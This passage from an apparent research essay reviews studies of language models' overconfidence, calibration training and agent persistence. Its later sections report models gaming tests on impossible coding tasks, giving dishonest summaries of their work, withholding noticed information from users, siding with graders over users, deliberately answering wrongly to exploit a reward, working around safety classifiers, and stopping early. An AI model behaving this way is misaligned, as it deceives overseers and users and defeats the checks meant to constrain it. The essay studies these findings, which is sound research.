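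The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and earned much more by the ninth offer than at the start. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half the contracts by the fifth offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning about nothing. Greater general ability didn't guarantee learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. The models that learned still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%.

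In the models that learned, forecasts fell only modestly while the number of accepted contracts fell sharply. This can happen when most forecasts are just above the model's threshold for accepting a contract. Suppose a model accepts only contracts that it gives more than an 80% chance of success, and its forecasts for ten contracts are 81%, 82% and so on up to 90%. It accepts all ten, but if every forecast drops by six points, it accepts only four.

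The models that learned became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could do. They earned more because they began to use their existing forecasts to choose tasks. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 with the highest forecasts, and can do 35 of those, it makes $20. It can do this without improving its forecasts, even if they are all too high, as Omar's were.

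Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. Nearly all the choices a model made with a given amount of money fit a single cut-off in its forecast chance of success. The cut-offs were above 50%, the point at which a $1 bet is fair, so the models were averse to risk. This caution partly offset their overconfidence, much as overconfidence offsets a dislike of effort in Waldman's evolutionary model.

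In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and made a new forecast of their own success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest model in the experiment. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at forecasting than the others.

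This is the opposite of the loss of confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work for its forecast, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy that was watching the agent work.

### Judging oneself and judging code

The forecaster in Kaddour and colleagues' study was a separate copy of the model, so its errors may reflect how models judge code more than how they see themselves. An optimism bias about oneself should be weaker when the work is someone else's. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models may have recognised that GPT's work was better, since GPT solved more of the tasks, so GPT's preference for its own patches may not be favouritism. Both were also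 overconfident about each other's patches, so much of the error seems to come from mistaking plausible code for correct code.

This explanation doesn't cover forecasts that a model makes before anyone has written any code. Those may have a different fault. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. For one task, the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. Since 88% is a reasonable estimate of how a good agent would do, Qwen3.5-9B may have judged the task correctly but failed to account for its own limits.

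### Hard tasks and easy tasks

People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy's formula, which mixes a prior expectation with noisy evidence, produces this effect even if people have no wish to look good. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study failed at most of their tasks, so one would expect them to overestimate their success somewhat.

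Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model then gave its confidence that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. Official life tables provided the true probability.

| Margin allowed | Average confidence | True probability |
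|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The same models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Most underrated themselves on science trivia and college entrance exam reading questions, where they did very well, and overrated themselves on logic puzzles. On the life expectancy questions, the five models that reason before answering averaged 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% success rate, so they had almost no overall bias. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% success rate.

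Moore and Healy's formula gives a rough idea of whether the hard-easy effect could explain Kaddour and colleagues' results. Suppose the models' prior estimate was that they would solve 80% of coding tasks in general, perhaps because most of their earlier tasks were easier. Their forecasts after seeing the patches would then imply a weight on this estimate of 0.64 for Claude, 0.84 for GPT and 0.95 for Gemini. These weights are high, but it is reasonable for a forecaster that can barely tell good patches from bad ones to rely on its general estimate. The formula can't explain Gemini's forecast of 99% before the work, because that would require a prior estimate of at least 99%.

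Suvarna and colleagues gave the same models an easier and a harder set of tasks, so their results are harder to attribute to task difficulty.

| Model | Easier set: solved | Easier set: overconfidence | Harder set: solved | Harder set: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

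Overconfidence grew with difficulty, consistent with the hard-easy effect, but only by two or three points. On the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by almost half, and its forecasts fell nearly as far. GLM-5.2 was overconfident even on a set where it solved almost three-quarters of the tasks. The forecasts followed difficulty fairly well but were too high on both sets, which is closer to a real bias than to the effect of noisy evidence.

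Models seem to be worse at judging difficulty within a single set of problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that they could recognise the hardest problems. For the rest, their judgement of difficulty had little relation to how often they solved the problem.

### Stated confidence and action

The argument that agents need optimism is about the beliefs that make them act, so it matters whether models act on the probabilities they state. Barkan and colleagues suggest that they do, since a model's stated confidence predicted which contracts it would accept.

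But a model that had accurate estimates and exaggerated them when reporting would pass the same test. For example, such a model might report 80% when its internal estimate is 50%, and accept any contract with an internal estimate above 50%. An observer would see a cut-off at 80% and conclude that the model was both overconfident and averse to risk, when it was neither. Exaggerated reporting can't fully explain the behavior of a model like GPT-4.1, which kept taking contracts that earned it nothing, but it is harder to rule out as the full explanation for the models that learned to make money.

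A model's stated confidence can also have almost no connection with its actions, so an agent can apparently act boldly without forecasting success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for each correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for each wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, even when told to use their confidence to decide. On a very hard exam, the small model GPT-5-nano had an average stated confidence of 51%. Under penalties of 10 or more, it would have avoided almost all its losses by answering only when its stated confidence was high enough to justify the risk.

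Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted these decisions better than they predicted whether the answers were right. In models that don't reason before answering, the probability the model assigned to its answer while producing it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. That probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 51% to 68% for stated confidence. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. Flanagan similarly suggested that people's rosy statements express a "can do" attitude rather than a belief.

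Something inside the models does seem to work as confidence, though. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) found a pattern of internal activity in the model Gemma 3 27B that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones. They then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model worked through 500 multiple-choice questions that it was free to decline. The next table converts their results to counts per 100 questions.

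| Internal confidence | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly lowered | 33.5 | 20 | 14 |
| Strongly raised | 93 | 50 | 43 |

This experiment is the closest AI equivalent of those that randomly raised some people's expectations. More confidence made the model attempt far more questions, while its accuracy on those it attempted fell slightly, from 59% to 54%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the two versions do about equally well, with net scores of about 7 and 6. The confident version does much better if mistakes carry no penalty, and much worse if the penalty is large. A lower threshold for answering could have produced the same change, but Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence and about a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence to decide whether to answer.

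Gemma's willingness to decline contrasts with Wang and colleagues' results. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues told their models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and GPT-4o then declined 57% of the questions. Because a model's threshold for acting can shift this much, it is risky to infer overconfidence from what it attempts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, let models either solve a problem or delegate it, and every model attempted more problems than it solved. The models may have overrated themselves, but a model that knew it had a 40% chance of success would also attempt a problem if it saw little harm in trying.

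### Newer models

Newer models score much higher on SWE-bench Pro than the models Kaddour and colleagues tested. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives scores of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the older models solved 22% to 35% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' sample. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts after doing the work averaged 61%. If Fable 5 made the same forecasts, it would be underconfident by 19 points. An average gap between forecasts and success therefore goes out of date when models improve, unless their forecasts rise by the same amount.

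Some newer models underrate themselves. In preliminary tests reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own by more than 10. In the main experiments, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take them. People are known for the opposite error, the planning fallacy. A general optimism bias would have made the models' forecasts too short.

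Newer models are still poor at telling good work from bad. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to accept or reject finished code without telling them who had written it. The models were right only 53% of the time. The Claude models accepted most of the incorrect code, while GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the correct code. So models that are similarly bad at judging code can err in opposite directions, perhaps because they were trained differently.

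Cuadron and Gupta also tested the models on chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. Claude Opus 5 completed 62% of the chains and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. If agents had to overrate themselves to work well, Opus 5 should have done worse than Opus 4.8, because it mostly underrated its scores in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests.

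## Whether training for success makes AI models overconfident

Even two Claude models can err in opposite directions about their own scores, so overconfidence may depend on how developers train a model. Researchers can test this by changing the training. At least five explanations could account for why so many models are overconfident, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
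|---|---|
| Optimism improves task success, so training for success favours it | Correcting a model's forecasts makes it succeed less often |
| Graders reward confident answers | Overconfidence grows when people or other models judge the answers, but not when a program checks them |
| Models imitate confident human text | Models are overconfident before any training for success |
| Training data keep mainly successful attempts | Overconfidence grows when developers discard failed attempts |
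| Nothing in training scores the forecasts | Overconfidence lasts until training scores the forecasts, then falls at no cost to success |

Optimism is useful to the model only if it improves task success. If the other explanations are right, it is a habit or a side effect, and developers could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks.

### Learning more from wins

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that training for reward produces optimism. In the experiment, Claude 1.3, a model now long out of date, played slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines, which paid out either 25% or 75% of the time. The model visited each casino 24 times and saw only the result of the machine it chose. It could learn only from the list of past results in its prompt.

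Schubert and colleagues then fitted learning rates to the model's choices. The best-fitting rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones, a larger gap than people show in the same task. Taken literally, these rates mean the model would come to value a machine that pays out 25% of the time as if it paid out 74%.

In a second task, the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid. The pattern reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from bad results than from good ones. Both asymmetries favour the choice the model has just made, since the machine it chose looks better and the one it rejected looks worse. In a third task, the prompt described some plays as someone else's. The model learned about equally from the good and bad results of those plays, so it didn't learn more from good results in every case.

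Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such tasks, and found the same three patterns. They suggest that the asymmetry may be rational, and Hoxha and colleagues showed in simulations how it can help by cancelling noise. But networks trained in this way come close to ideal Bayesian learners, which give good and bad results equal weight, so it is unclear how they could also be optimistic.

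Learners that look optimistic may not be biased. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, shows that an unbiased Bayesian player looks optimistic when researchers fit its choices with a model that has separate, constant learning rates for wins and losses. A Bayesian who starts with no idea how often a machine pays out moves its estimate a third of the way towards the first result, but only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth, because it has more evidence by then. Late losses therefore hardly change the estimate, and the player stays with the same machine. Because the fitted model's learning rates can't shrink, it can fit this behaviour only by giving losses a low rate. Godara found both optimism about chosen options and the reverse pattern for rejected ones when fitting the model to players that had neither bias.

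Godara wrote about experiments on people, but Schubert and colleagues' models also assume constant rates, so the same artefact could explain their networks' apparent optimism and might explain some of Claude's. Asking the model to estimate how often each machine paid out would have been a more direct test.

Later studies have not settled this. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested four other models on five tasks. The models' average learning rate was 0.48 for results that supported their choice and 0.17 for results that went against it. This repeats the combined pattern, but the study made the same assumption of constant learning rates and did not separate chosen from rejected options.

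Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on 100 choices between two options that each paid out 25% of the time. With the settings that made the models' answers least random, they picked the same option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. This was stubborn but didn't lower their expected payout, since the other option was no better. The study fitted only one learning rate, so it can't show whether the models learned more from wins than from losses. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models also tend to keep their first answer when they get contrary advice.

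Models can also respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models changed their estimates of a patient's risk more after signs that the patient was getting worse than after equally strong signs of improvement. This result would be surprising if every agent that pursues reward learned more from good news than from bad.

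### Learning from successful attempts

Developers often have a model attempt many tasks, discard the failures and train the model to imitate what is left. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and works out what it does to each action:

new chance of an action = old chance × (success rate after that action / overall success rate)

Russo proves that if a model learns this exactly, its success rate never falls. If all actions succeed about equally often, the model hardly changes. For example, a model that picks equally often between two options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% will shift to picking the better one only 50.5% of the time.

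Imitating successful attempts reproduces the actions taken but not the luck that helped them succeed. Suppose a courier can take the main road, which gets him there on time 60% of the time, or a short cut over a level crossing, which works only when the barrier is up, as it is half the time. After 100 trips each way, he has 60 successes by road and 50 by the short cut. Someone who imitated the successful trips would take the short cut about 45% of the time, down from half, which is a small and sensible shift towards the road. But the barrier was up on all 50 successful short-cut trips, so someone who learned about the crossing only from those trips would expect it to be up every time, much like the planning algorithms that assume success.

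Russo points out that this kind of luck plays no part when a model only writes text, because nothing happens except the model's own choice of words. It still affects agents that depend on websites or other people.

A model's forecasts are a harder case because forecasting is also something the model does, so it can imitate forecasts too. The next example is inferred from Russo's formula and uses invented numbers. In this example, a model makes 100 attempts and begins each with either a confident or a doubtful forecast.

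| Opening | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70 | 35 | 70% | 85% |
| Doubtful | 30 | 6 | 30% | 15% |

Of the 41 successes, 85% have confident openings, so a model trained to imitate them may learn to sound more confident than the record of all 100 attempts warrants. If a confident opening means a 50% chance of success and a doubtful one means 20%, the original model is perfectly calibrated, with an average forecast and a success rate of 41%. Whether the new model is overconfident depends on why the confident attempts went better.

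| Why the confident attempts went better | New average forecast | New success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model made them, and the new model copies its tone but not its skill | 46% | 41% | 5 points |
| Opening confidently led to better work | 46% | 46% | None |
| The tasks were easier | 41% | 41% | None |

In the second case, confidence helps the model succeed, as it did for William James's mountaineer, so the new model's higher forecasts are justified. In the third, a model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones opens doubtfully only on the hard ones, so nothing changes. If it can't tell them apart, it will open confidently 85% of the time on both and become overconfident. This seems quite possible, since many models are poor at judging which tasks they can do.

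Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same successful solutions and also training one copy on the forecasts from all 100 attempts. If discarding failures causes overconfidence, that copy should be better calibrated than the other and just as good at the tasks.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses failures, by making the actions that led to them less likely. In the standard method for maths and programming, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

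Researchers have worried for some time that reinforcement learning damages calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after the later training that made it an assistant. More recent work allows a closer comparison. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so the answer was often uncertain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B on maths.

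In the next table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate within groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Test | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Discrimination, before and after |
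|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions like those in training | 40%, 63% | 53, 37 points | 54%, 50% |
| Damani and colleagues, new kinds of question | 53%, 54% | 40, 46 points | 54%, 50% |
| Ma and colleagues, maths, stated confidence | 46%, 57% | 44, 37 points | 61%, 53% |
| Ma and colleagues, maths, probability of producing the answer | 49%, 60% | 31, 25 points | 80%, 75% |

Calibration error fell on the kind of task the models had practised and rose only on new kinds of question. The figures in Damani and colleagues' study imply that after training, the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, compared with an average of at most 93% before. Its confidence rose on both kinds of question, but it got better only at the practised kind, where its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

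Discrimination got worse in all four comparisons, and this is arguably the greater loss, since a statistical correction can't repair it.

Ma and colleagues also describe how training for success can raise one kind of confidence without any false belief. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it gives the likelier answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, it will be right 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time, so training pushes it to do that. The probability that it produces this answer rises to 100%, though the answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. In their experiment, the average probability of the model's answers to a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. That number mostly measures how firmly the model has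 settled on an answer, so the model will seem very overconfident to anyone who reads it as a forecast.

Training for success can't be the original source of the overconfidence in Damani and colleagues' study, because the model was already very overconfident before they trained it. This fits the idea that models become overconfident by imitating human text, in which people rarely say their own answers have a 30% chance of being right. Hayes and colleagues found a hint that models can pick up habits of judgment from text alone. Like people, a model trained only to predict text overvalued slot machines that had beaten the machine next to them, at least when the prompt pointed out which machine had won. But neither result shows directly that confident writing makes models confident.

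Later training can move optimism in either direction. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models about the chances of good outcomes and of their opposites in 60 scenarios. Fourteen models leaned towards the good outcomes, while Anthropic's two leading models leaned towards the bad ones. Training as a chat assistant reduced the bias in all five Qwen models compared before and after, and increased optimism in all four of Meta's Llama models. These forecasts were about events in general, not the models' own success, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that making a model useful requires making it more optimistic.

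### Rewards for guessing and for pleasing the grader

A reward for right answers can also make a model look overconfident when it isn't. Adam Kalai and colleagues have argued that scoring models only on how many answers they get right encourages them to guess, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Even a model that judges its chances of being right with perfect accuracy should therefore answer every question.

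As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a threshold *t* and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

If graders prefer answers that sound sure, that might explain why a model would state high confidence, which guessing doesn't explain. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. Such a model would learn to give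 confident answers if graders preferred them, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

Confidence rose in the studies by Damani and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, even though programs checked the answers without scoring tone. Graders' preferences therefore can't explain those results.

### Scoring the forecasts

The best way to find out whether overconfidence helps a model is to train it to be accurate about itself and see whether it gets worse at its tasks. Damani and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward:

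reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is the same as in the Brier score. The next table shows the reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

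The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. That average is the square of the chance, so finding better answers also raises it. At 80%, it would be 0.64. Under the ordinary reward, the model would average 0.6 in all three rows of the table, so it would have no incentive to give one forecast rather than another.

Tan and colleagues show that Damani and colleagues' reward is equivalent to a weighted total score on Kalai and colleagues' quiz. Suppose a model takes the quiz at every threshold and answers whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence. If low thresholds count for more than high ones in the right proportion, its total score exactly equals the reward. Stating a confidence is therefore like choosing the thresholds at which to answer.

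Damani and colleagues trained one pair of models on the questions with missing paragraphs and another pair on maths.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
| New tasks after that training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |
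| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| New tasks after maths training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 points | 25 points |

Accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, and the largest change was an improvement. If the model's overconfidence had contributed much to its success, removing nearly all of it in the first test should have lowered accuracy by more than one point. Discrimination in that test improved from 50% to 69%.

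When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model whose training scored its forecasts had an error of 9 points without those instructions. This supports the explanation that models are overconfident because training doesn't score their forecasts.

Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tried Damani and colleagues' reward on Qwen3-8B. They also tested their own method, which rewards the reasoning and answer only for the accuracy of the answer, and the stated confidence only for its accuracy as a forecast.

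| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Coding accuracy | Coding calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 57.4% | 37 points | 32.0% | 39 points |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5% | 14 points | 26.7% | 23 points |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 13 points | 31.4% | 22 points |

The coding columns show one of the three coding tests. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points there with the combined reward, and by 7 points on one set of competition maths problems, though that set has only 30 problems. With separate rewards, the model did about as well as with the ordinary reward. (The ordinary model's maths accuracy was 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so separate rewards probably didn't improve its maths.)

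Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that, in an overconfident model, adjustments that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. An adjustment that lowers confidence therefore tends to undo some of what the model has learned about answering. This is a problem for developers, but it comes from using one combined score to teach two skills. The model with separate rewards solved just as many problems with much less overconfidence, so the loss doesn't support the idea that a model has to overrate itself to solve problems.

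A badly designed calibration reward can make a model look unmotivated. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for the accuracy of its confidence, its success rate fell to almost zero. The model could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. In some cases it answered "Unknown".

Doubling the confidence penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula had a similar but more selective effect. With that change, a model whose chance of being right is below 50% gets a higher reward by failing on purpose. On questions like those in their study, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones, from 42% to 23% on the medium ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy fell because the reward favored giving up, not because the model had become realistic about its limits and lost heart.

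Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that avoid this flaw but differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Of all training experiments, this comparison comes closest to assigning optimism at random. The table lists the rewards in order, from the one that most favours overconfidence to the one that most discourages it, and gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on medium-difficulty questions for each.

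| Reward | First maths set | Second maths set | Questions with missing paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Punishes underconfidence more | 74.7% | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| Punishes both equally (Damani and colleagues' reward) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Punishes overconfidence more | 75.7% | 36.1% | 41.6% |
| Punishes extreme overconfidence most heavily | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% |

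Models trained with the rewards near the top were generally more overconfident, as intended. This made very little difference to accuracy in the first and third columns. In the second maths set, accuracy was lower when the reward penalized overconfidence more, and it fell steeply in the last row.

That drop is the best evidence in these studies that discouraging overconfidence can hurt performance. However, the last reward sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. A wrong answer with 99.9% confidence is penalized by 5.9, while a right answer earns at most 1. A few such penalties might have disrupted learning, whether or not confidence is useful. The same reward did little harm on the other two sets, and Damani and colleagues' more moderate one came within 1.4 points of the ordinary reward on this set.

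Newer methods mostly try to make forecasts easier to learn. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can learn only from the confidence levels it states during training. If it always says 95%, it can't learn that 30% would have brought a higher reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) directly trains a separate readout of the model's confidence instead of relying on rewards for stated numbers. It also makes the model learn more from confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The paper reports that accuracy and calibration both improved in maths and programming.

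A defender of useful optimism could still object that most of these models state their confidence after answering, when doubt can no longer reduce their effort. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) comes closer to answering this objection. It trains a model on the gap between its forecast and the outcome, and reports better performance and calibration on single questions and on a multi-step personal-assistant task. The multi-step task is a fairer test because a model that forecasts failure could stop trying before the task is done.

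## Whether AI agents need optimism to keep working

An agent can have good reason to try without expecting to succeed. If it has a 22% chance of winning $10, it should pay up to $2.20 for an attempt. An agent with the same chance that believes it is 77% will pay up to $7.70. (The percentages are Gemini 3 Pro's success rate and its average forecast for finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study.) If an attempt costs $1, both agents should try. If it costs $5, only the overconfident agent tries, and it loses $2.80 on average.

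Repeated failure is evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible, and the agent has a 44% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, so its first attempt at a random task succeeds 22% of the time. Each attempt costs 1. After two failures, the next attempt has a 10.5% chance of working, which is just enough to justify the cost. After three, the chance falls to 6.6%, and an agent with accurate beliefs stops. An agent that starts out 95% sure that each task is possible stops only after eight failures.

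| Agent | Attempts before giving up | Tasks solved | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 41% | 1.7 |
| Overconfident | 8 | 50% | −0.2 |

The overconfident agent would score higher on a benchmark that counts only successes. But a developer could get that higher score from the accurate agent by telling it to ignore the time and resources that attempts use. That agent would then keep trying without changing its forecasts.

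### Instructions to keep going

Developers often make agents more persistent by telling them to persist. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model from 2025, recommends an instruction to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". Without it, a model may hand control back to the user too early, as a chatbot does after each reply. The guide combines this instruction with reminders to look things up instead of guessing and to plan each step. Together, the three raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of a coding benchmark by close to 20%. In a separate comparison, planning raised the pass rate by 4%, but the guide gives no separate figure for persistence.

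OpenAI measured the coding scores but not the model's confidence, so we can only infer whether optimism played a role. In the guide's sample prompt, OpenAI tells the model that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet. That assurance might make the model more hopeful, but it is also accurate, because the benchmark's tasks come from real software problems that people have fixed. In the same prompt, OpenAI warns of hidden tests and tells the model to keep checking its work.

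Those warnings matter because the model is supposed to stop only when it is sure it has solved the problem, so an agent that overrates its work stops too soon, while a doubtful one keeps testing. Optimism could still prolong effort if the agent expects to succeed eventually but doesn't assume it already has.

The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, still tells developers to ask for persistence, but it also lists reasons to stop, such as being concretely blocked or facing an irreversible action. One suggested instruction tells the model to verify its work before finishing. Another, "Do not second guess yourself", sounds like a request for confidence but follows advice to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. The guide gives no scores or forecasts to show whether these instructions change what the model believes.

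### Stopping early and claiming too much

Some agents still stop too soon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that people inside the company who tried the model complained of hesitation, early stopping and unnecessary questions, and that the model sometimes told users to go to bed. An agent might behave like this because it expected to fail or because it had learned to leave decisions to the user, and complaints about its behaviour can't show which.

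False claims of completion look more like optimism. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that the model catches its own bugs "instead of declaring victory early". The model also solved 69.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, up from 64.3% for its predecessor. If earlier models said they had finished because they believed it, their optimism was making them work less.

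They may not have believed it, though. According to the same system card, recent models are increasingly likely to notice relevant information and not mention it to the user. A model that reports success while internally representing the work as faulty has an honesty problem, and correcting its forecasts wouldn't solve that.

Digital Applied (2026), reviewing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time in one evaluation, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 also scored 29.3% on a hard coding benchmark, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. These figures make it hard to argue that agents have to exaggerate their progress to finish difficult work, though they don't show that honesty helped Fable 5, because it is also more capable in other ways.

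### Impossible tasks

Researchers can separate persistence from ability by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task. For instance, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the test or writing code that treats 7 as a special case.

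Zhong and colleagues told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw in them. On realistic software tasks made impossible by contradictory tests, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

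Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task request human intervention, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Nobody asked the models to estimate their chances of success. But if GPT-5 had kept going because it expected to pass honestly, it should have had little reason to take the exit. It seems more likely that it kept going because it had no other acceptable way to finish. The exit may also have prompted it to consider that the tests might be wrong.

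Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions against cheating lowered these to 20% and 37.5%. A later model, Mythos 5.1, sometimes worked around safety classifiers to complete a task, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Agents like these don't lack persistence, and they might be safer if they gave up more readily.

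### Distress after repeated failure

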